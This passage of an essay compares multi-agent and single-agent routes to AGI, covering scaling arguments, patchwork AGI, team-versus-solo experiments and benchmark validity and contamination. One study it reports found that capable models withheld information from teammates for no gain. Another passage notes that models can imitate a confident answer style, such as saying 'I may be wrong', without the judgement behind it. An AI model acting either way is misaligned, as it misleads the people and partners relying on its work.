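K × N^(1/D − 1/d)

With 10 agents, a million examples, D = 20 and d = 4, this gives 0.63, so the agents' error would be about a third lower.

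However, the formula omits the effect of splitting the data among the agents. Each agent has only N/K examples, which multiplies its error by K^(1/d), about 1.78 here. Liao and colleagues include the split in their first equation but drop it in the next. Restoring it raises the ratio to 1.12, so the agents do slightly worse than the single model.

| Training examples | Single model's error | Agents' total error, as published | Ratio | Agents' total error, with the data split | Ratio |
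|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

With a billion examples, the agents still perform better after the correction, because the specialists' error falls faster as data grows. The omission affects how much data the agents need, but not the long-run result.

Another questionable step, this one unfavorable to the agents, is that the formula adds up all ten agents' errors even though each input goes to only one of them. If the tasks are equally common, the average error with a million examples is 0.056 rather than 0.56, and the corrected ratio falls to about 0.11. The agents do much better by this measure, so the case for them depends on the two exponents, 1/20 for the single model and 1/4 for the specialists.

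That difference comes from assuming that only the specialists can use the structure of the data. Liao and colleagues suppose that real data lies on low-dimensional surfaces, one for each task, but they make the single model learn as if examples could appear anywhere in the 20-dimensional space. A single model could use the structure too, simply by answering each new question from the most similar examples in its training data. If the tasks are clearly different, those examples will come from the same task as the question, for which the model has about 100,000 examples, as many as a specialist has. Its error would then be close to the specialist's, and the specialists' advantage would mostly disappear.

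### Routing inside one model

The specialists also need a router to send each input to the right agent. Liao and colleagues first assume that the router makes almost no mistakes, then estimate its error rate. If the router is a neural network, keeping the same bound on that rate with a hundred times as many agents would require a hundred times as many routing examples. They conclude that the ideal system has enough agents to specialize, but not too many to route. Their printed formula doesn't support this, because the term they describe as falling with the number of agents actually rises.

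If a router can learn to recognize tasks, so can part of a single model. Many language models already use a *mixture of experts*, in which a gate inside one network sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues accept that this design fits their analysis of routing, but reply that agents can do more, since each has its own parameters, can reason in several steps, can use tools, and can pass work along in complex arrangements. These differences are real, but the calculation of the error ratio doesn't use any of them. At most, the calculation supports specialization, which one model can have internally.

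Liao and colleagues extend the analysis to networks in which one agent's output becomes another's input, so errors can build up. If five agents are each correct 95% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the chain succeeds only 77% of the time. They recommend placing critics after long chains and votes before important decisions to reduce the errors passed along. This is sensible engineering advice, but they also attribute the failures of current multi-agent systems to poor arrangement. Unless they specify a good arrangement in advance, no failed experiment could count against the claim that many agents are necessary.

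### Whether breakthroughs need many minds

Singer and Garzino Demo reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They think "the ambitious project", their term for AI that surpasses people in every intellectual arena, can succeed only if researchers build diverse teams instead of one supreme model. They point to the long dispute over the cause of peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers settled on excess stomach acid. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, and by 1984 they had strong evidence for it. If all the researchers had reasoned alike, they might have dropped the idea.

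They argue that diverse groups search more widely, take longer to settle on a wrong answer, and can include both cautious and bold members. They say a mixture of experts lacks this diversity because its sub-networks train together and tend to share blind spots. Asking a model to criticize its own answer has the same weakness.

The history of ulcer research is good evidence that research benefits from variety, but weak evidence about AGI. Every ulcer researcher already had general intelligence before joining the debate, and people who never contribute to a breakthrough have it too. The argument is more relevant to superintelligence, or to definitions of AGI that require major discoveries, such as Hassabis's test with general relativity.

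It is also unclear how many models the argument requires. Singer and Garzino Demo accept diversity from different training data and architectures, but also from random variation between copies of a model and from prompts that give copies different perspectives. One model prompted first as an economist and then as a political theorist could supply some of that diversity. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further and describes the reasoning of a single model as an "AI town hall transcript". If an internal conversation counts as many agents, the claim that AGI needs many agents does not rule out a single model.

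### Drexler's AI services

In Drexler's model, called comprehensive AI services, a single general agent is unnecessary, and high-level services would come before one. He doesn't claim that such an agent is impossible. A service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Complex services call on simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others.

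A fixed collection of services would eventually receive a request that none of them could handle. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. For example, if a client wanted help restoring medieval manuscripts, development services could work out what the job required, build and test a suitable system, and improve it after use. The collection as a whole could therefore learn, even though the system that restored manuscripts might be unable to learn anything else. Drexler writes that the "C" in his model's initials, for "comprehensive", is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

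Drexler expected separate systems partly for reasons of efficiency. He thought an efficient translation program, for example, would never plan a route for a vehicle. But one language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems, and developers find it worthwhile to keep those abilities together. His description of how services combine has held up better, since models do use search engines, code interpreters and other agents. He also predicted that people would probably build general agents anyway unless someone actively prevented it.

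### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to agents that already exist. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and suggest that it may first appear as *patchwork AGI*, a network of agents that has general ability even though no single agent in it does.

Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyze the trends, and agent A combines everything into a summary.

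That is true only because the example divides the tools among the agents. If agent A could search, read filings and run code, it might not need the others. The example shows how a network can have an ability that its members lack, which is enough for the patchwork hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out a single agent with the same ability.

The economic argument gives a reason to expect networks of agents even if one agent could do everything. The most advanced models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Demand then produces many specialized agents, along with software that sends each job to a suitable one. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than a product that one company launches. Common standards for connecting agents would speed this up by making it cheaper to pass work between them.

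Falling prices could weaken the argument. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year on average. Suppose a job costs $10 with a general model and $1 with a specialist, so using the specialist saves $9. If both prices fall 13-fold, the specialist saves only 69 cents. A company that spends $1 per job on finding and checking specialists would then do better to use the general model for everything, unless those coordination costs also fell below 69 cents.

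Genewein and colleagues also note that specialization in current groups of agents is often superficial. The agents may be the same general model with different prompts, and the group often benefits from working in parallel rather than from having different skills. Such a group could still finish a large job sooner, but it is less like a patchwork of complementary abilities.

A simpler argument is that a group should reach any threshold at least as early as a single agent, because it can include the best agent and, if coordination takes little effort, give it all the work. The patchwork hypothesis goes further and predicts a period when networks have general ability but no individual agent does. How long that period lasts depends on how fast single models improve. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025, most models could manage only software tasks that took a person less than three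 hours. Within a year the best could handle tasks that took a person about a week, which leaves less for a network to add.

### People inside the network

A network might also hire people for the jobs its agents can't do. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that this could make patchwork AGI trivial, because almost any group with enough people in it can do what people do. They therefore consider what the people contribute, and say the network would still qualify "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the goals and coordinate the work while people only carry out narrow expert or physical tasks.

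By this standard, a network could qualify if it planned a building's renovation and hired an electrician to install the sockets, but not if it asked the electrician to do the planning. The distinction is reasonable for judging who is in charge. However, a tester who wants to know what AI can do should report the human contribution separately, so that the network doesn't get credit for the electrician's ability to wire a house.

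### How to recognize a patchwork AGI

A company that builds a single powerful model can test it before release. Nobody may be in a position to do this for a network whose agents belong to many companies. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces better software for assigning tasks, and that people might not notice at first. They suggest monitoring:

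- whether networks routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental abilities
- how complex a task the most capable groups can complete
- how often new collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability
- whether stable clusters of agents form that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores"

The last of these is only indirect evidence, since agents could exchange messages constantly and achieve nothing.

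*Superminds Test* (2026) defines the first sign mathematically. A group has collective intelligence if it does better on a task than its best member would alone. Adding more agents, or more capable ones, doesn't guarantee this, because agents that never read one another's work are still working separately.

Bullard describes group ability with *coalitional skill games*, in which each player has some skills, each task requires some skills, and a group can do a task only if its members together have every skill required. In the financial example, agents B, C and D have one skill each and the analysis needs all three, so no pair can complete it. The model is useful for deciding who should work together, but it assumes that agents who have the skills can combine them. Real agents may misunderstand one another or lose information when they pass it on.

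The first sign on the list would miss one important kind of patchwork. A network of 1,000 specialists could cover everything people routinely do and always send each task to the right specialist. The network would have general ability that none of its members had, but it would never do better on a task than the member best at that task, because some member could solve each task alone. Tomašev and colleagues mention this sort of routing when they describe how a patchwork could work. Testers would therefore also have to compare the range of tasks the network can do with the range of its most versatile member.

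### Treating a group as one system

The main definitions are mostly written for one agent. Legg and Hutter score an agent, Chollet scores a system, and Hendrycks and colleagues score "an AI". These definitions can also cover groups, because a functional definition ignores what happens inside the system. If a group receives requests through one channel and sends back one answer, a tester can treat it as a single agent. A person talking to the group might not know how many agents it contains.

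Drexler objects that a group is "structurally inequivalent" to a single agent. A client can ask one agent for a plan and then ask its competitor to find the flaws, but not if everything goes through one channel. This difference matters a great deal for controlling AI systems but less for measuring their ability, and Drexler's own model includes a service that gives clients a seamless interface to all its other services.

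Defining the group is harder, because an open market of agents has no fixed membership, and a tester who can't tell which agents took part can't repeat the test or calculate its cost. A group should also have to behave like one system over time. If a customer tells the billing agent about a change of address and the delivery agent sends the next parcel to the old address, the group has failed to learn something one of its members was told. A single employee who did the same would seem forgetful.

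Chollet's definition is also a problem for large collections of specialists, because sending a task to an agent already trained for it shows skill but little ability to learn. A group would do better if it could build a new specialist from a few examples, as Drexler's development services are supposed to do.

### One person or a large organization

If the AI can be a group, it isn't obvious that the human comparison should be one person. An electrician, a nurse, an accountant and a few hundred other workers could together do most kinds of skilled work competently, although hardly any individual could. Whether a group of AI agents with the same range had reached "human level" would depend on whether the definition meant the level of one person or of a group.

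In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at the level of a single median human, but require artificial superintelligence (ASI) to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do. They chose such a high threshold for ASI partly to avoid having to distinguish precisely between individuals and groups. One ASI could consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel, so comparing it with one expert would mean little.

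They illustrate the standard for ASI with a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years, using the technology of 2010. An ASI has to reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build an ASI and ask it for the answer. A system that matched human experts at everything but didn't surpass them would fall between AGI and ASI.

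This makes judgments about superintelligence less dependent on how one counts agents, but not judgments about AGI, since a group of narrow agents might match the median person even if each member fell far short. Genewein and colleagues discuss groups mainly as a route from AGI to ASI, in which many already general agents form something like an automated corporation. Tomašev and colleagues expect groups to matter before any single agent is general. The two accounts, which share Matija Franklin as an author, are compatible.

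### What a tester would examine

Testing the best single agent is the most useful way to check the claim that general ability requires coordination among agents. If one agent reached the human baseline across the required range of tasks, the claim would be false, however well groups performed. Failure by today's best agent would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because a later agent might succeed. The tester would also have to decide beforehand whether a mixture of experts or a model that argues with itself counts as one agent.

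To find out whether AGI appears first in a group, a tester would need to measure the best groups and the best individual agents repeatedly, on the same tasks and with the same tools. Both should also get the same total computation, because ten agents can use ten times as much as one. A single agent might do as well as the group if it used the extra computation to think longer or try again.

To test the claim that a group of agents can count as AGI, a tester would put the whole group behind one interface, keep its membership fixed, record any human help, and give it the same tests as a single system. The tests should run over several weeks and include facts and corrections given to only one member. A group that passes meets the functional definition being tested, unless that definition explicitly requires a single agent.

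Testing coordination as an *ability* means putting one agent into many different teams. Its partners should include people and unfamiliar AI systems, and some should be mistaken or have information that the agent lacks. The tester could then replace the agent with a person of median skill and see whether the team does better or worse. Universal intelligence already includes this ability in principle because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, computable environments include cooperative tasks. A benchmark that an agent takes alone doesn't measure this ability.

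## What experiments show about teams of agents and single agents

Teams of AI agents often get better results than a single agent, but they also use more computation. Many published comparisons don't give the single agent the same amount of computation, and when researchers do, much of the apparent benefit of teamwork disappears.

### Three ways to spend extra computation

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, distinguishes three ways to use extra computation. *More thinking* means letting one agent reason for longer. *More samples* means running a model several times separately and combining the answers by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. *More agents* means that at least one run reads what another has written, and it is the only one of the three that involves coordination.

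In a 2025 experiment by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzes, a single run got 67.0% of the answers right, averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark. A debate among five agents got 71.5%, and a vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read one another's, got 74.7%. Voting without the debate was more accurate and took less computation.

In PACE, coordination counts as helpful only if a team beats non-communicating agents that use at least as much computation. A benefit is ruled out if non-communicating agents do equally well with no more computation than the team. Debating takes more computation than producing the same number of answers separately, because the agents also have to read one another's messages. In one PACE test, five agents debating for three rounds produced 15 answers but used as many tokens as about 22 separate attempts.

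Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. Teams beat a single run in 123 comparisons that also included a result for repeated sampling, which matched or beat the team in 53 of them. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points behind sampled or budget-matched baselines. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits and one supplied 180 of the 516 team configurations, so this average isn't an estimate for the whole field. The nine also include the two experiments described next, so the average doesn't independently confirm them.

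### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which date from 2025. The latest version of the paper covers 260 configurations, up from 180 in the first two versions. Each configuration is one model, organized in one way, on one benchmark. The researchers compared five ways of organizing the work:

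- **Single agent:** one agent does the whole task.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** a lead agent assigns subtasks and checks the results.
- **Decentralized:** all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the others, who can also exchange some messages directly.

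The table gives average success rates.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Centralized team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Junior analyst's research | 35% | 63% | 63% (centralized) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% (decentralized) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 62% | 66% (decentralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 51% (hybrid) |
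| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% (hybrid) |

In the paper's best-known result, central coordination raised performance on Finance Agent from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 80.8% in relative terms. The work is easy to divide because one agent can study regulatory news while others read company filings and assess operations. A single agent did these searches one after another and covered too little material.

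Most of that gain didn't depend on communication between agents. The independent agents never communicated, yet they improved on the single agent by a relative 57%, to about 55%. Communication and central checking therefore account for roughly eight of the 28 points.

Every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent on PlanCraft. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third handled the crafting. The extra messages between agents used computation without making any step easier.

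Across all six benchmarks, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%. The Finance Agent benchmark accounts for nearly all the gains, and without it the average would be a loss of about 15%.

The teams may have had larger budgets than the single agent, although the design called for equal ones. Kim and colleagues gave both the same limit on total iterations and report matching their reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also say the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. If the teams did use more, their losses are stronger evidence against coordination, and their gain in finance is weaker evidence for it.

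### What "17.2 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agents already failed about half the tasks. Kim and colleagues put the teams' failure rate at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

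A lead agent plausibly catches mistakes that independent agents would pass on, and centralized teams did better than independent ones on most of the benchmarks. But the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for their other measures of coordination.

They also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, a result reflected in the title of the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The threshold is only a rough guide. Decentralized teams beat a single agent that scored 63% on Workbench, and centralized teams did worse than a single agent that scored 34% on Terminal-Bench. The statistical term behind the threshold is also no longer statistically significant when the researchers account for similarities between results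 on the same benchmark.

The largest teams had nine agents. With the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, used up to 32 agents to build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew. They didn't test whether one agent could have done as well with the same total number of tokens.

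### Questions that need several facts

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled thinking more directly by giving one agent or a whole team the same maximum number of thinking tokens. They used multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. For example, to say where the composer of a film's music was born, one must first find out who the composer was. They tried five team designs, including debates, specialized roles and a chain of agents that each handled one step.

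The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain of agents | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

On average, teams outscore the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens the best team is 0.3 points behind the single agent, so "match" is more accurate than the "outperform" in the paper's title. The single agent also tended to use less of its token allowance.

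Debate did well in some cases that the averages don't show. With 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 47.0% of the harder questions correctly using debate and 41.9% as a single agent. But the single agent scored 45.5% when the prompt told it to consider different interpretations before answering. As with the harness on ARC-AGI-3, a small change in the setup removed much of the difference.

### Why messages can lose information but not add it

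Tran and Kiela explain their results with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's members write after reading C. The theorem states:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The messages can't reduce that uncertainty more than the original material does. A summary of a police file, for example, can omit a clue but can't add one that wasn't in the file. A detective with the whole file can do at least as well as a colleague who has read only the summary, because the detective could write the same summary and reason from it in the same way.

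This assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Real models can miss a detail deep in a long text that a good summary would put first. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that one model, Qwen3-30B, received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better than the chain of agents. At 70%, the chain was clearly better. Hiding 70% of the tokens had a similar effect, but deleting them did not. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what an agent meets in a long document.

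The theorem also covers only information and leaves out the work of using it. The axioms of mathematics may contain all the information needed for a proof that takes decades to find. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that an agent with limited computation can improve by using more of it on the same material, and that exchanging messages is one way to do this. The theorem therefore can't show whether a team or a single agent will do better when both use the same amount of computation.

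### When a fixed budget should favor a team

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, worked out mathematically when a team of agents should outperform a single agent. In their main model, agents answer a yes-or-no question and vote in small groups. Each group sends its majority answer to a group above it, until one answer remains.

A hierarchy is useful because an agent can read only a limited amount. An agent with a context window of 200,000 tokens, for example, can combine at most 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each. Liu and colleagues prove that, without such a limit, one agent reading every report could do at least as well as any hierarchy.

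They measure performance by its lead over guessing. As long as that lead is small, each layer of voting multiplies it by:

α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g)

Here γ is how reliably messages get through, ρ is how strongly the agents' mistakes coincide, and g is the gain from a majority vote among agents whose mistakes are independent, which is 1.875 for groups of five. If α is 1 or less, the lead shrinks toward zero as the hierarchy gets deeper.

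If α is above 1, the team's lead grows in proportion to its budget raised to the power s, where s = log α ÷ log(group size). A single agent's lead grows in proportion to its budget raised to the power β. The team can beat the single agent only if s is greater than β and the budget is large enough to make up for the part used for messages. The table uses invented values for groups of five.

| Message reliability (γ) | Shared mistakes (ρ) | α | s | Effect of ten times the budget on the lead |
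|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.53 | 0.26 | 1.84 times as large |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 1.32 times as large |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.81 | None | Fades with depth |

With β = 0.2, a single agent's lead would become 1.58 times as large, so only the team in the top row could overtake it. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which pushes a team toward the lower rows. Liu and colleagues also prove that s can't exceed 0.5 in this kind of hierarchy. If a single agent improves at least that fast with extra computation, a team can't outpace it by adding voters.

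The theory explains why one team can succeed while a similar-looking one fails, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on simulated voters. The voting model also omits the division of labor that helped on Finance Agent. Researchers would have to measure γ, ρ and β for a real team and its task before they could predict whether the team will outperform a single agent.

### When each agent has part of the evidence

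PACE identifies three conditions under which communication between agents could help. One is that no agent can see everything. The others are an outside check that rejects wrong changes and a mix of models that make different mistakes.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested how agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, choose when the evidence is split among them. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favored the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six other facts, and those six together pointed to the right candidate. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% when they voted without discussion.

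Guessing would have scored 25%, so that result does not show a benefit from communication. Agents that received messages about other questions scored 24.8%, so the relevant messages did more harm than irrelevant ones. Every agent disclosed all its private facts in only 6% of cases. A single agent with all ten facts was right 92.5% of the time.

On ordinary exam questions, where every agent saw the same material, debate scored 1.5 points below repeated sampling at equal cost, with an uncertainty range from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. Debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts. These results may not hold for the strongest models, which might share evidence much better.

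### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The largest known case of AI teamwork looks very different from these experiments. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how coordinated agents solved a roughly 90-year-old open problem about the equations of fluid flow. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in finite time when a smooth force acts on it.

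OpenAI launched the effort on September 1, 2026, using an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. The company divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate, gave them tools for running code and reading a stored copy of the internet, and assigned them several famous problems. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run.

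A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to convert it into a form a computer could check. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Most of the computation therefore went into the agents' own work rather than messages to one another.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million.

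The Navier–Stokes run shows that thousands of agents can work on one hard problem despite the overhead. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that teams of more than three or four agents spread a fixed budget too thinly. Their systems had about 4,800 reasoning tokens for a whole task, while the Navier–Stokes run used roughly 13 million output tokens for each of its 10,000 agents.

Using many agents also saved time. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. This is a strong practical reason to use many agents, even if one could eventually find the same proof.

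OpenAI reports no comparison that would show whether coordination was necessary. The most practical test would have been to run 10,000 agents separately and let a proof checker pick out any correct proof. If they had succeeded as often as the coordinated agents, repeated sampling would explain the success. The agents did build on shared results, including the Euler solution, so coordination may well have helped. But people directed some of the sharing, and the model improved during the run, so we can't tell from one success how much each of these contributed.

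The method is also in dispute. Scientific American reports that it resembled the one the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The pair had already solved a version of the Euler problem, which suggests that a small team could make some progress with this method.

### Which claims about coordination the evidence supports

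The experiments give little support to Liao and colleagues' claim that general ability *requires* coordination among agents. A single agent matched the teams on most kinds of work and beat every team at sequential planning. The teams' advantage on Finance Agent shows that dividing work can help, but a stronger single agent might reach the same score. None of these experiments covers the full range of human tasks, so they also don't show that one agent can do everything.

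The patchwork hypothesis, that general ability will appear first in a network of agents, remains open. The Navier–Stokes group is the most impressive example of what a group can achieve, but its members all ran on the same powerful model, so it wasn't a patchwork of limited specialists covering one another's gaps. If teams help less as models improve, as Kim and colleagues suggest, the period in which only a network is general could be short or might never occur.

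The Navier–Stokes run is only partial evidence that a group of agents can count as AGI. It shows that a group can produce a single result of the highest difficulty with people redirecting it, but not that the group could also learn a new job or follow a film.

The evidence best supports treating coordination as a separate ability that solo tests can miss. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) finds that models that do well alone often do worse when they must collaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

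*More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight models that were told to maximize the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that couldn't help from agents that could but didn't. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing from it. Small rewards for sharing made these models cooperate more, and clear procedures roughly doubled the performance of models that had lacked the ability to help.

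## What a passed test can and cannot prove

Some models that do well alone withhold information from their teammates, so a high score on solo tasks doesn't show that a model works well in a group. Every claim that a system is AGI depends on a similar inference, that a system that succeeded at the tested tasks would also succeed at untested ones.

Statistics can justify generalizing from a sample of test questions to the pool they came from. If a model correctly answers 95 of 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool, its success rate over the whole pool is probably between 89% and 98%. But correct answers to exam questions on contract law, however many, cannot by themselves show that a model would advise a client well, because the exam does not test that task. That conclusion needs a separate reason to think that the same ability produces both kinds of success.

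### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure qualities, such as personality, that they couldn't observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to AI by separating the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from its tasks and its scoring rule. In the benchmark GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school math word problems, and an answer scores only if it matches the answer key exactly. A high score is evidence of mathematical reasoning only if performance on these problems is connected to performance on the rest of mathematics.

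A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity, 32% included a human baseline, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More than a quarter took at least some of their tasks from whatever datasets were easily available, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. If the questions come from an exam that bans calculators, for example, the examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, and success won't predict how a model handles harder ones.

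### Why an exam that works for people may fail for machines

A short exam can reveal what a person understands because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every poem, so one or two questions will expose it.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically when a passed test shows understanding of a concept. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that classifies every possible example as valid or invalid. People hold only a limited set of interpretations. A *keystone* is a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they hold the right interpretation. But a machine's possible interpretations may include some that no person would hold. The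 machine could then answer every keystone question correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere.

Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. They also misclassified more than a quarter of examples, compared with the half that random guessing would have misclassified.

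These models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the failure rates are out of date. The argument also exaggerates how consistent people are, since many football fans can recite the offside rule and still apply it badly. But the argument does explain why a bar exam is better evidence about a law graduate than about a language model, since examiners have much more experience of how graduates go wrong than of how models do.

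Researchers can also check whether benchmarks measure different things by comparing how they rank models. Two tests of reasoning should rank models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as strongly as tests of the same ability agreed with each other. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

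In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

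This doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, since more training tends to improve both, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that general ability may drive many of the scores. Still, high scores on five such benchmarks may provide much less evidence of broad ability than high scores on five independent tests would.

### Contamination

A model's test score is poor evidence of its ability even on similar tasks if it saw the answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an example from February. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from public projects, and companies had been reporting scores on it for over a year. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem to test what they remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce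 the original fix or specific wording from the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its solution, including line numbers, from only the problem's identification number.

The benchmark also had faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. If no model could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so a much higher score would have been better evidence of leaked answers than of skill.

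OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

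### Training aimed at a benchmark

Developers can train a model for a benchmark without seeing any of its questions, much as schools coach pupils for an exam. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) make this comparison in *Machine Psychometrics* and add that models can also learn the style of a good answer. For example, a model may write "I may be wrong" without being any better at judging when it is wrong.

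The Tiny Recursive Model shows how well a narrow system can do on a test of general ability. It is a network designed for puzzles, with only seven million parameters. According to Chollet and colleagues, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, not far below the 53.5% that won the 2024 competition. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 8%.

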